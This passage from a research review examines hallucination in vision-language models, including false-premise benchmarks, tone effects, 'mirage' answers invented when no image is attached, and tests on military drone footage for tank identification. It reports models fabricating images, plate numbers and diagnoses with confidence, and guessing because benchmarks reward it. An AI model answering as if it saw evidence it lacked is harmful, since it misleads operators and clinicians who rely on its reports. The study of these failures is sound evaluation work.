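*When Prompts Override Vision* measured how much difference this makes with the HalluScope benchmark, which has two sets of 3,000 COCO images and four questions about each image. For a baseball scene, three of the questions are whether there is a bat (present), a statue (absent and unrelated) and a baseball cap (absent but plausible). The fourth is what logo appears on the batter's cap, even though there is no cap.

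To choose the plausible object, the researchers scored how strongly pairs of objects go together with pointwise mutual information:

PMI(a, b) = log[p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

This score is positive when two objects appear in the same image more often than chance predicts. They summed each candidate's scores with every object in the image and picked the absent candidate with the highest total. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on one of the two sets. In the last column, an answer is correct if it rejects the false premise.

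| Model | Present object | Unrelated absent object | Plausible absent object | False premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 98.6 | 94.1 | 64.9 | 41.6 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 97.5 | 85.6 | 61.2 | 29.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 92.5 | 97.9 | 86.8 | 59.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.0 | 97.2 | 81.5 | 64.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.8 | 91.1 | 54.6 | 6.3 |

All five models did worse on plausible absent objects than on unrelated ones, and worse again on false premises. The last two columns cover the same objects in the same images, so the gap between them is the minimum share of images in which a model denied that the object was there when asked directly but still went along with a question that assumed it was. LLaVA-1.5 correctly answered "no" about the plausible object in 54.6% of the images but rejected the false premise in only 6.3%, so its minimum is 48%. The minimum is 23% for InternVL3.5 and 17% for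 Qwen2.5-VL. A weak encoder cannot easily explain these cases, because the encoder received the same image both times, although some of the correct "no" answers may have been lucky guesses.

The fourth question differs from the others both in its false premise and in asking for an open answer, which gives the model no ready-made way to say "no". The results do not show how much of the drop comes from the open format. An open question without the false premise, such as "What is the batter wearing on his head?", would help separate the two effects. The labels also contain some errors, because object detectors and another VLM decided which objects were absent. All five models are small and open, so the rates are weak evidence about the largest models of 2026.

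### The tone of the request

*Tone Matters* (Hong, Jiang et al., 2026) tested whether more forceful wording leads models to invent more information. The researchers generated 600 images in which the requested information was missing, such as a badge with a blurred name or a clock without hands. Each image was paired with five increasingly forceful prompts. The mildest asked whether the name was clearly visible, and the strongest demanded the name "without refusal, explanation, or deviation". Three open models, MiniCPM-V 2.6-8B, Qwen2-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, gave 3,000 answers each, and people judged whether each answer contained invented information.

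All three models invented far more at the second level than at the first, but the rates did not rise steadily after that. Qwen3-VL's rate fell between the second and third levels, and MiniCPM-V's fell at the fifth. Hong and colleagues suggest that hostile wording can trigger refusals that models learned in safety training.

The big jump between the first two levels is probably closer to the false-premise effect in HalluScope than to an effect of tone. The first prompt is a yes-or-no question about whether the name is visible, while the second politely asks the model, without any pressure, to transcribe the name, which implies that it is legible.

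*LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger version of the experiment, with 800 images and nine open models. It added 200 scenes with a missing object, such as a speaker at a podium without a microphone. Across all the images, DeepSeek-VL-7B's hallucination rate rose from 38.6% at the mildest level to 63.8% at the strongest, and Qwen3-VL-8B's rose from 21.4% to 37.6%. InternVL2.5-8B's rate stayed between 14.1% and 14.6% at every level. The small Gemma 4 model's rate peaked at 13.5% at the middle level and fell to 0.1% at the strongest. These figures are approximate at best, because the paper gives two different averages for InternVL2.5-8B, 3.4% and 14.4%.

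The results for absent objects are more reassuring, because several models almost never reported them at any level of pressure, even though they often invented names and times. How often a model fills in missing details may therefore poorly predict how often it reports absent objects.

The prompts about objects changed more than the tone, however. At the fourth level, they told the model to "err on the side of PRESENT" when uncertain, and at the fifth to answer "present" unless it was completely certain that the object was absent. A model that follows these instructions lowers its threshold for reporting a target, which makes its response bias, c, more negative. It will raise more false alarms, but it is doing what the user asked. Such instructions are plausible in military screening, where missing an armed person may seem worse than checking an unarmed one. A fair test would also measure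 how many more real objects a model finds with these instructions, but this benchmark cannot because the object is always meant to be absent. An automated check also passed only 78% of the images in one of the two object categories, so a few may show the object.

In the microphone example, a model's answer changed twice as the wording of the prompt changed. The model answered "absent" at the first two levels. The third-level prompt included an instruction to look for small, blurred or partly hidden microphones but still to decide from the visual evidence. The model then answered "present" and explained that a microphone was probably built into the podium. It gave the same answer at the fourth level and returned to "absent" at the fifth. It reported a confidence of 95 every time, so a user could not have told from the score that a different wording would reverse the answer.

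### Images that conflict with common sense

Changing the image while keeping the question fixed removes the problem of wording. *When Model Priors Conflict with Visual Evidence* (Chen, Hu and Luo, 2026) does this with CDH-Bench, a set of 300 image pairs. Each pair has one ordinary image and one unusual one. For example, one shows a normal dog and the other a dog with two heads, and the question for both is how many heads the dog has. The pairs cover counts, attributes and relations between objects, and the questions are either multiple choice with four options or yes-or-no.

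Chen, Hu and Luo had Qwen3-VL-32B and LLaVA-1.6-34B score every possible answer with and without the image, and took each model's highest-scoring answer without the image as an estimate of what its prior favoured. In most categories, when a model was wrong about an unusual picture, it tended to choose that answer. The pattern was strongest for counts and relations. The chosen answer was also usually correct for the ordinary picture in the pair, much like the familiar numbers that Vo and colleagues' models gave for altered animals. Chen, Hu and Luo go further by measuring the prior in the same model instead of inferring it from what people find familiar.

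They also tested whether weakening the prior would correct the errors:

corrected score(y) = score with image(y) − λ × score without image(y)

The scores are log probabilities, so λ sets how much of the prior's log odds to subtract. In the earlier example, underweighted evidence gave a 62% chance of a rifle. Setting λ to 0.5 reduces the prior odds from 4:1 to 2:1, which lowers that chance to 45% and restores the answer "no rifle".

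In the experiment, λ varied from question to question, and the program changed an answer only when the corrected scores clearly supported another one. On multiple-choice questions about 230 unusual images, these changes fixed 21 of Qwen's errors and made 3 of its correct answers wrong, raising its accuracy by 7.8 percentage points. For LLaVA, they fixed 17 errors and made 1 correct answer wrong, raising accuracy by 7.0 points. On the ordinary images, accuracy changed by only 0.4 points in either direction.

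These corrections are good evidence that the prior caused some of the errors. But the prior also helps in normal cases, and Chen, Hu and Luo warn that subtracting too much of it can spoil correct answers about ordinary pictures. Most vehicles do have the usual number of wheels, and a model that discounted this would make new mistakes when the view was poor.

The nearest military equivalent to the pictures in CDH-Bench would be a familiar vehicle in an unusual state, such as a tank with its turret missing, but the benchmark does not test such pictures. Its questions also supply a fixed set of answers, so it shows what models choose when the right answer is among the options, which may be easier than producing that answer in a free description.

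### Degraded video

Drone footage is often blurred, noisy or heavily compressed. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *DIQ-H*, studied how such degradation affects a model's answers over more than 500 video sequences, none of them specifically military. They simulated 12 kinds of defects, including motion blur, sensor noise and compression, and asked questions as each sequence progressed. Some sequences began with degraded frames and then became clear, so they could see whether early mistakes persisted.

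Degrading the images raised LLaVA-7B's hallucination rate from 16.9% to 27.5%. This large increase does not show that the model gave the visual evidence too little weight. If the prior odds favor a rifle by 4:1 and blur weakens the evidence against one from 6:1 to 2:1, a model that weighs both correctly will put the chance of a rifle at 67%. A model can avoid this error only by having a better prior or by abstaining when the image is poor.

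Lin and colleagues illustrate the persistence of errors with a model that mistakes a red car for a blue truck in one bad frame and keeps reporting the truck after the picture clears. Their recovery rate, the share of initial errors that a model eventually corrects, was 78.5% for GPT-4o, 75.3% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 41.2% for LLaVA-7B and 38.9% for Phi-3-Vision. Larger models recovered more often than smaller ones from the same family, with Qwen2-VL's rate rising from 42.5% at 7 billion parameters to 58.3% at 72 billion.

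These figures are not an exact comparison between models, because the severity of the degradation depended on each model's performance on earlier frames. A small VLM, Qwen-VL-7B, produced many of the reference answers after a filtering step, and some of these will be wrong. The hallucination rate also counts every incorrect claim, including misclassifications such as calling a car a truck. All 16 models are older, so the pattern of persistence is a better guide to current systems than the rates.

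### Rival explanations

The evidence does not support a single cause of hallucination. Researchers have proposed weak encoders, lost attention to the image, co-occurrence in the training data, and errors carried forward from earlier words. Some of the experiments above distinguish between these explanations better than others.

A weak encoder is unlikely to explain errors on false premises and overstated counts, because the same image led to a correct answer when the researchers changed the question or switched off a few attention heads. Augustin and colleagues' comparison of three LLaVA-NeXT models with the same encoder also suggests that the language model matters. For ordinary false alarms, though, a weak encoder remains a serious possibility given the NoLan results. Li and colleagues' finding that models tend to answer questions incorrectly where the connector loses detail also supports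 this possibility. Small targets in large frames seem especially likely to be affected by this loss of detail.

*Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) tested models that zoom in on part of a picture before answering. It replaced the first crop that each model requested with one that either centred on the target or left it out, which removed most of the difficulty of seeing small objects. One model, CodeV, wrongly reported the target in only 0.7% of the crops without it. That false-alarm rate alone would make CodeV look excellent, but the model also missed the target in 87.9% of the crops that contained it. These rates give a sensitivity of about 1.3 and a response bias of about +1.8, which is an extreme tendency to answer "not there". An expectation of plausible objects cannot explain CodeV's errors. Other models in the test had the opposite bias.

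The lost-attention explanation is that a model relies less on the image as its own text grows. This cannot account for a wrong "yes" at the start of an answer, before the model has written anything. HalluScope's yes-or-no questions produced many such errors. A model could still pay too little attention to the image from the beginning, or attend to the wrong part of it. The masking test in *Contrast Where It Matters* suggests that misplaced attention causes at least a few of these errors.

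*To See or To Please* (2026) replaces the image with a blank one to tell some of these failures apart. If the model does not detect that the image is blank, the problem lies in perception. A model may instead detect the blank but not use that information, or the blank may shift its answer probabilities without changing its answer. In the last two cases, the model fails to use information it had, and the paper argues that these cases need different fixes.

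The effect of co-occurrence in the training data is harder to test. HalluScope selected plausible objects that appear alongside the visible ones, and models reported them much more often than unrelated objects. But it calculated these associations from labelled COCO images, not from all the models' training data. Plausible objects may also look like something in the picture, as a baseball cap looks like a batting helmet, so some of the errors could be misclassifications unrelated to learned associations. *From Routing Signals to Selective Review* describes benchmarks that delete an object from a photograph but keep the contextual cues in the rest of the scene. Even these benchmarks cannot trace an association to the training data, which would require training otherwise identical models on data in which different objects appear together.

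A model's earlier errors explain little about its mistakes in one-word answers, but they matter in conversations and video. Zhong and colleagues showed that a false description earlier in a conversation can sharply lower accuracy. DIQ-H is weaker evidence for this mechanism because its recovery rate counts a mistake as persistent even if the model would have made it on the clear frame alone. An experimenter could test whether the model's earlier answers caused the mistake by deleting them and asking about the same clear frame again.

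### A request to "locate the armed men"

None of these experiments used a military tasking prompt such as "locate the armed men". This wording implies that the image contains men, that there is more than one, and that they are armed. In the closest tests, researchers asked a model to draw a box around an object that was not in the image.

*GroundingME* (2025) includes requests to locate things that are absent from the image. It reports that models did poorly on these, while people checking a mixed sample of valid and impossible requests were 91% accurate. According to *Where Does Proposal Selection Fail?* (2026), 201 of the benchmark's 1,005 requests are of this kind, and a system passes them only if it abstains. Models did much better in a small test in *Beyond Answering* (2026). Qwen3.5-9B correctly drew no box for any of the 13 absent targets, and AURA 2.0, a model built on it, drew none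 for 11 of them. However, the images came from COCO, and a model that failed 20% of the time would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of passing all 13 requests. Qwen3.5-9B also marked a visible handbag as absent and scored only 76% overall, compared with 94% for AURA 2.0, so part of its success may reflect a tendency not to draw boxes.

The prompt "locate the armed men" would probably produce more false alarms than a neutral question, though this is an inference from HalluScope and the counting experiments. If an image shows farmers carrying tools, a model can satisfy most of the request by drawing boxes around the farmers. Each box would imply that the man inside is armed, even though the model never wrote that he had a weapon. A reviewer who checked only whether the boxes contained men would miss the error.

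*Where Does Proposal Selection Fail?* uses a test design that would suit this problem well. It takes 729 descriptions of objects in photographs and pairs each with a version that changes one attribute so that the description no longer fits anything in the image. A model gets credit for a pair only if it locates the original object and rejects the altered description, so a model that always draws a box or always refuses could not do well. A military version could pair "the man carrying a shovel" with "the man carrying a rifle" for the same photograph.

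Asking "Is anyone in this image holding a weapon?" would remove the assumption that armed men are present. All five models in HalluScope did better when asked directly about an absent object than when the question assumed it was there. But the neutral question still mentions a weapon, so it would probably not eliminate hallucinations.

A leading request could also make an operator count the same suspicion twice. Suppose an operator has reason to believe, at odds of 2 to 1 (67%), that a group of men is armed, and the image gives no evidence either way. If the model reports armed men mainly because the request mentioned them, and the operator treats the report as independent evidence favoring that belief by 5 to 1, the odds rise to 10 to 1. The operator is then 91% sure that the men are armed, when the right estimate is still 67%.

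## What models say when the image is missing

When a prompt asks about an image but doesn't include one, a model has only its language prior to draw on. It should say that the image is missing. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found in *Mirage* that leading models often describe an image anyway, and they call such an answer a mirage. In a mirage, the model invents the whole image rather than adding a false detail to a real one, as in ordinary hallucination. A mirage can still be correct by luck if it fits the image the user meant to attach.

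### Two hundred questions without pictures

Asadi and colleagues wrote a test called Phantom-0, which has ten questions in each of 20 categories, including X-rays, licence plates, crowds and satellite views. They sent each question as text, with no image or further instructions. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, all from 2025. On average, the models answered as if they could see an image more than 60% of the time.

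The answers could be very specific. Gemini 3 Pro counted 98 people in a missing crowd photograph and read "BYR 3342" from a missing Texas licence plate. For a missing tissue slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

Asadi and colleagues then added a common evaluation instruction to base statements on "the visual evidence in the data". The mirage rate rose to between 90% and 100% for most models. Stating "Number of attachments: 1" in the prompt also raised the rate. Models detected the missing image more often in consumer chat apps than through the programming interfaces that developers use, but the false attachment count seemed to remove this difference.

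GPT-5 judged the responses, and its instructions make the rates somewhat rough. It counted every response that neither mentioned a missing image nor expressed uncertainty as a mirage, even if the response described nothing visual. The results for individual categories are also imprecise because each category had only ten questions. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) also supports the overall finding, with mirage rates of 57.3% to 75.0% for 14 models on questions from ten domains, before a mirage detector is added.

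### Benchmark scores without images

Asadi and colleagues also ran four models on six benchmarks with the images removed, and compared the results with the models' normal scores:

mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images × 100%

For example, GPT-5.1 correctly answered 456 of the 1,042 questions in MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, without seeing any images. Its accuracy was 43.8% without the images and 61.5% with them, so its mirage score is 43.8 ÷ 61.5, or about 71%. On average, the four models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without the images. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks at the upper end.

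The mirage score does not subtract lucky guesses. If every MicroVQA question has five options, random guessing gives 20% accuracy, which alone would give GPT-5.1 a mirage score of 33%. Subtracting 20 points from its accuracy both with and without images lowers its score from 71% to 57%. The problem is worse for VQA-RAD, a radiology benchmark that Asadi and colleagues used in a yes-or-no version. A model that scored 80% there with images could get a mirage score of about 63% by guessing randomly without them.

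One of the paper's claims also conflicts with its reported results. Asadi and colleagues write that for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was higher than the accuracy that images added. But they also report that Gemini 3 Pro answered 335 MicroVQA questions (32.1%) correctly without images and scored 68.8% with them. The images therefore added 36.7 points, more than the model scored without them. Its results on MedXpertQA-MM, a medical benchmark, show the same pattern.

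Some of the accuracy without images probably comes from familiarity with the benchmarks. The prompts named the benchmark, and Gemini 3 Pro did worse without images when the name was left out. The wording of the questions can also give away a lot. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On held-out questions it beat all the leading vision-language models they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had trained on questions from the same benchmark, so the result is stronger evidence that the questions contain clues than that the radiologists performed poorly.

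To get a fairer comparison, Asadi and colleagues removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image. This left 23–26% of the questions in three benchmarks, and GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. The procedure also discards many questions that do require the image, because three independent random guessers would get at least one correct answer on 49% of five-option questions. GPT-5.1 had guessed wrong from the text on all the remaining questions, which can push its score below chance, so 15.4% is not a reliable measure of its visual ability.

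A military benchmark could have the same weakness. If the answer to most of a dataset's questions about tanks is "T-72", a model can score well without using the image. Running the test again without images would reveal this.

### Invented disease and invented threats

Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe a missing medical image and give a final diagnosis. They used five kinds of image, such as a brain scan and a photograph of a mole, and repeated each request 200 times. "Normal" and responses without a diagnosis were among the most common results, but diagnoses of disease outnumbered them overall. The diseases often included urgent conditions such as melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

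The wording of the request may have contributed to this bias. It asked for a "final diagnosis", which suggests that there is something to diagnose, and it falsely stated that one image was attached. Doctors also order scans mostly for people with symptoms, so a model could learn from real cases that disease is common in such images. The experiment did not compare the model's answers with the actual share of healthy scans, so it cannot show whether the model overstates how common disease is or repeats the frequencies in its training data. The experiment also tested only one model.

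A vision-language model might similarly invent weapons or armed men when it receives a military prompt without the image. The medical results are weak evidence for this hypothesis because the training data and the questions are different. A direct test would send a request such as "Describe this drone image and report any threats" several hundred times with no image attached. It would also need a neutral version, such as "Describe this drone image", to separate the effect of the word "threats" from the effect of mentioning a drone image.

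A reassuring mirage can also be dangerous. When Asadi and colleagues asked GPT-5 to interpret a chest X-ray without supplying the image, it wrote a structured report with a finding of no acute abnormality. The military equivalent would be a model reporting that a road is clear when the camera has sent nothing, which could lead to a missed target.

### Why telling a model to guess lowered its accuracy

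Researchers who build benchmarks often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess, so they can find questions that don't need the image. Asadi and colleagues compared this method with leaving out the image without telling the model. GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three benchmarks they used when it was told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university-level questions, its accuracy was lower with the instruction in 23 subjects, higher in 5 and the same in 2.

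Asadi and colleagues propose that the model works in two ways. When it is explicitly guessing, it reasons cautiously from the obvious clues in the question. When it answers as if an image were there, it also uses subtler patterns linking the benchmark's questions and answers. If this is right, the usual method misses many questions that a model can answer without the image.

That practical conclusion holds whatever the mechanism, at least for this model, because it scored higher without the instruction. The evidence that the model has two ways of working is much weaker. The added instruction included a statement that the image had been removed, a direction to guess and a request for a written reason, and any of these could have changed the accuracy. Adding them one at a time would show which mattered. Asadi and colleagues did not examine the model's internal states, and they acknowledge that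 their account of the mechanism is an inference.

The result does not show that the model forms anything like a mental picture. The model could describe glomeruli in a kidney slide by producing text that usually accompanies such questions, without representing them visually.

### Reading mirages from internal states

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this behaviour inside two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. They wanted to know whether a model can ignore an image it has been given. They could not tell this from its output alone, so they ran each question with and without the image and compared the two responses.

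They labelled a response to a real image "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in very similar words without the image, and "non-mirage-like" if its response without the image was that it could not answer or was uncertain. They left out most other cases. These labels are only a rough guide, because a model that reads an X-ray properly may still give the same answer both times if the X-ray happens to match what it would describe without the image.

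Ben-Levi and colleagues then trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict the label from a model's internal activations. They reworded questions to build pairs in which one wording led to a mirage-like response and another did not, to stop the probes from relying on a question's topic. The table shows accuracy across all the benchmarks combined for probes on the language model's main stream of activations. Guessing would give about 50%.

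| Classifier, trained on the paired questions | Ovis2.5-2B | Qwen3-VL 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the response only | 64.9% | 52.2% |
| Activations with the image | 72.2% | 61.2% |
| Difference between activations with and without the image | 91.8% | 77.4% |

Some of the behaviour can therefore be read from internal states, but the ordinary probe was only seven to nine points better than a classifier given only the words. In a larger dataset without the pairing, the word classifier did better than the ordinary probe for both models. The much stronger figures in the last row are partly a result of the design, because the labels come from comparing a run with the image to a run without it, and this probe has access to the same two runs.

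Ben-Levi and colleagues found no detectable signal in the vision encoder or the connector, which suggests that the difference between the two kinds of response arises in the language model. Based on differences between benchmarks, they also hypothesize that there are two kinds of mirage, one in which the model answers directly from the text and one in which it builds a false visual representation. Testing this would require changing the activations to see whether the answers change, which they did not do.

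### When it pays to answer

A model could avoid mirages by abstaining, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that common tests discourage this. Their argument is about language models in general and does not depend on images.

Kalai and colleagues begin with pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. Even if the training text contains no errors, some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work them out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know" in these cases, but most benchmarks give no credit for that. Of the ten popular benchmarks Kalai and colleagues examined, nine scored answers only as right or wrong.

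Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs k points and an abstention earns 0. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p)k

This is above zero only when

p > k / (1 + k)

If a wrong answer loses k points, a model should always answer when k = 0, since a guess might earn a point and cannot lose one. With k = 1, it should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. This threshold rises to 75% with k = 3 and 90% with k = 9. Developers who select models by their scores on tests with k = 0 will tend to choose models that guess.

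In target identification, the penalty k for a wrong answer depends on how people use the answer. A false report of a tank does little harm if it only makes an analyst look again, but it does enormous harm if it leads to a strike on a civilian vehicle. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the prompt so that one model can adjust to different uses.

This rule would not eliminate mirages, because it depends only on the chance of being right. In the earlier checkpoint example, the text alone made a rifle 80% likely. With k = 3, answering "rifle" without an image earns an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so a model that follows the rule should answer. It would abstain only with a higher penalty, such as k = 9. An operator who asks what the camera shows already knows that guards often carry rifles, and needs to know whether the image adds anything. A test for target identification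 should therefore penalise any answer given when the image is missing, even a correct one.

It is also unclear how well models follow a stated penalty for wrong answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on factual questions. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but at penalties of k = 3 and k = 9 all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

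Small models seem to respond even less to the size of the penalty. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open text models. With a 75% threshold in the prompt, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 points, when abstention should have increased. Because abstention depended much more on that line than on the threshold, a high abstention rate is weak evidence that a model weighs the risk of being wrong.

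Without a stated threshold, a model may answer even when it is probably wrong. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that Gemma 27B tended to abstain only when its confidence fell below about 39%. By the formula above, that would be the best policy if the penalty for a wrong answer were about 0.6 points. These experiments all used text questions, so they do not show how the same models would treat a missing image.

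### What the training objective leaves out

Tests that reward guessing are one reason for models not to abstain. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, argue that the standard training objective for vision-language models is another. During this training, the model receives an image and a question, and the loss is lower the more probability it gives to the correct answer. Ahmed and colleagues compare the best possible model with the best model that ignores the image. The difference between their average losses is

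H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

Here A is the answer, Q the question and V the image. H measures the remaining uncertainty about the answer, and I is the information that the image adds once the question is known. If half the answers to a yes-or-no question are "yes" and the image determines the answer, ignoring the image raises the average training loss by 1 bit per question. If 90% of the answers are "yes", the increase is only 0.47 bits. Training therefore penalises a model less for ignoring the image when the answers are easier to predict from the text.

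This matters more in some subjects than in others. In the ten domains that Ahmed and colleagues studied, at least one of five commercial models answered 46% of the questions correctly without the image. But the accuracy gained from having the image ranged from about 1 point in one domain, where the argument is strong, to 77 points in another, where it is weak.

The other half of the argument is about inputs that never occur in training. If every training question comes with its proper image, the loss is the same whatever the model would do with a missing or unrelated one. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that the model then fills the gap with the images that usually go with such a question:

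p(answer | question, no image) = Σ p(answer | question, image) × p(image | question)

The sum covers all the images that might accompany the question. Suppose 80% of the pictures that come with "What is the guard holding?" show a rifle. A model that reads images perfectly would then answer "rifle" with 80% probability when it has no image. This kind of filling in, which statisticians call imputation, could also explain the bias towards disease, because people tend to collect and ask about images that show something noteworthy. Photographs in a military dataset may have a similar bias, since a road with a tank on it is more likely to be included than an empty road.

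The mathematics shows that training does not penalise imputation, but it is still an assumption that models do it. A model could give the same answers by learning which words follow which questions, without representing any likely image.

One experiment by Ahmed and colleagues does support the broader claim that ordinary training encourages mirages. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B only on questions paired with their correct images. Its accuracy on real images rose from 49% to 56%, while its mirage rate on blank and wrong images rose from 45% to 96%. A developer who fine-tuned a model on well-labelled military photographs and checked only its accuracy could raise its mirage rate in the same way without noticing. Ahmed and colleagues then trained models to decline to answer when the image is blank or wrong.

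### When the sensor feed fails

If a camera link drops, the program may send the prompt without a frame. A faulty decoder may produce a black frame, or the program may resend an old frame or pick up one from the wrong drone. Asadi and colleagues warn that a model may respond to a failed upload with a confident description, and that other programs may then act on that description. In the *Battlefield 6* experiments, the commander model could not have determined whether the scout had received an image, and the prompt for checking tanks included no way to report a missing frame.

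Ahmed and colleagues compared some of these cases by keeping the question the same and replacing the image. They counted a response as a mirage if it answered as though the image supported the question, but not if it pointed out the problem or described what the wrong image showed. The rates below are for the standard version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Input | Possible cause in a sensor feed | Mirage rate |
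|---|---|---|
| Black image | Decoder fault or covered lens | 73.9% |
| Wrong image of the same kind | Old frame, or a frame from another drone | 37.5% |
| Wrong image of a different kind | Frame from an unrelated source | 23.7% |

Across all three inputs, ten standard models had mirage rates of 45% to 88%. These rates are probably too high, because people who checked a sample of responses agreed with only about 60% of the judge's mirage labels. Larger Qwen2.5-VL models did better, with a rate of 28% at 72 billion parameters compared with 45% at 7 billion.

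The black image produced the most mirages, but it is the easiest fault to catch without a VLM. Ordinary software can check that a frame has arrived and that its pixels are not all the same colour. These checks should run before the program writes the prompt, because a fixed template that mentions an attached image could make a mirage more likely when the upload has failed.

A wrong image of the same kind is harder to catch. An old frame of a road can look current, and a model might correctly describe a truck in it that left an hour ago. An accurate description of the wrong image is not a mirage by Ahmed and colleagues' definition, but the operator would still receive a false report about the present. If the two scenes look alike, the model cannot detect the error from the pixels alone, so the system needs to check the time and location recorded with each frame.

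The abstention rate is enough to test a model on black frames, because abstaining is always right when the question is about the scene. With degraded images, the rate alone is a poor measure because the right response depends on the question and on how much detail remains. A blurred frame may still show clearly that a vehicle has tracks but not the vehicle's exact model. One model that Ahmed and colleagues had trained to decline did so for 22% of sharp, valid images and for up to 75% as they blurred them. Whether 75% is too cautious depends on how many of those questions the model could still have answered correctly.

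## Tests on military and weapons imagery

A few groups have tested VLMs on military scenes instead of everyday photographs. Nearly all their pictures contain a vehicle, person or building that the model has to name or judge, so a model that tends to report tanks in empty fields could pass most of the tests. The tests are therefore much better at revealing misclassification and attribute hallucination than object hallucination.

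### Checking a detector's tank alerts

Barkley and colleagues recorded 55 ten-second clips of *Battlefield 6* from a drone's viewpoint. They chose only clips in which the detector had reported a tank. Fifteen showed trucks, excavators and light armoured vehicles, 20 showed destroyed tanks or infantry fighting vehicles (IFVs, which are lighter troop carriers with smaller turrets), and 20 showed working ones. All four VLMs were small open models that ran on a laptop in compressed form. Compression makes them small enough for a drone's computer but may reduce their accuracy. The table gives the number of correct answers.

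| Model | False tanks rejected (of 15) | Destroyed vehicles (of 20) | Working vehicles (of 20) | Tank or IFV (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 15 | 19 | 20 | 17 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 15 | 18 | 20 | 18 |
| Gemma3-4B | 12 | 16 | 3 | 11 |
| Gemma3-12B | 14 | 20 | 8 | 14 |

Both Qwen models rejected every false tank, and Barkley and colleagues conclude that their method eliminates 100% of false positives. Fifteen clips cannot support a claim that strong. If a model makes no errors in n trials, the highest error rate that would still give such a clean result one time in 20 is

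1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With no errors in 15 clips, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is about 18%, so a model that accepts nearly one false tank in five could have produced the same perfect score. Lowering that limit to 1% would require about 300 clips without an error.

The 15 clips also contained no real tanks. A model that answered "DENY" every time would have scored 100%, and its sensitivity cannot be calculated without a hit rate. The other tests included real tanks but asked about damage or vehicle type. The tests therefore do not show how many real tanks these models would have rejected, which matters a lot in a system that cannot recover a tank once the VLM has rejected it.

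Gemma3-12B judged all 20 destroyed vehicles correctly but called 12 of the 20 working ones destroyed, even though the prompt had told it that a working vehicle could be dirty or show minor wear. In a search for live threats, this attribute hallucination produces a miss, and troops who trusted the model's answer could drive towards a tank that can still fire at them.

In signal detection terms, the two Gemma models erred differently. Gemma3-4B classed 3 of the 20 working vehicles and 4 of the 20 wrecks as working. This gives a sensitivity (d') of about −0.2 and a bias (c) of about +0.9, so it showed no ability to tell working vehicles from wrecks and was strongly biased toward answering "destroyed". Gemma3-12B raised no false alarms, which makes its d' infinite. A common correction, adding half a case to each count and one to each total, gives it a d' of about 1.7 and a c of about +1.1. It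 apparently could tell the two apart fairly well, but its threshold for calling a vehicle working was too high. An engineer might recover some of its misses by reading the probabilities of the two answers and moving the threshold, but this would not help Gemma3-4B. With only 20 clips of each kind, all of these estimates are rough.

Gemma3-12B showed a similar preference when naming the vehicle type. It identified all ten IFVs correctly but only four of the ten tanks. In both tests it favored the option that the prompt defined first. This may be a coincidence, and reversing the order of the definitions would be an easy check. Barkley and colleagues also write that accuracy on vehicle types rose with model size in the Qwen family, but the difference was a single clip.

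The scout and commander experiment covered five scenarios. When Gemma3-12B played both roles, it sent the drone to the correct target, the working tank, in only one. When it received scout reports from Qwen3-VL-8B instead, it chose correctly in all five. Only the reports had changed, so this is good evidence that Gemma's visual errors caused the wrong decisions. The perfect scores for command are weaker evidence of skill because, according to the scoring rubric, the working tank was always objective A, and a commander that simply preferred the first option would also have scored 100%. The prompt also stated that a working tank posed the greatest threat.

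Barkley and colleagues suggest that a purpose-built VLM trained on classified military images would probably reach military-grade reliability. They did not train a model in their experiment, and Ahmed and colleagues' fine-tuning trial gives reason for doubt because training on correctly paired images increased both accuracy and mirages. Barkley and colleagues also used game footage in ordinary colour, so they did not test thermal or radar imagery.

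### Vehicles at long range

The 2025 study by Ranasinghe and colleagues is now mostly of historical interest, because its best models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. It included 2,595 photographs of eight vehicle classes from 1,000 to 5,000 metres away. In one version of the task, the model described the vehicle's features and then picked a name from a list.

| Model | 1,000 m | 2,000 m | 3,000–5,000 m |
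|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.6% | 73.5% | 36.4% |
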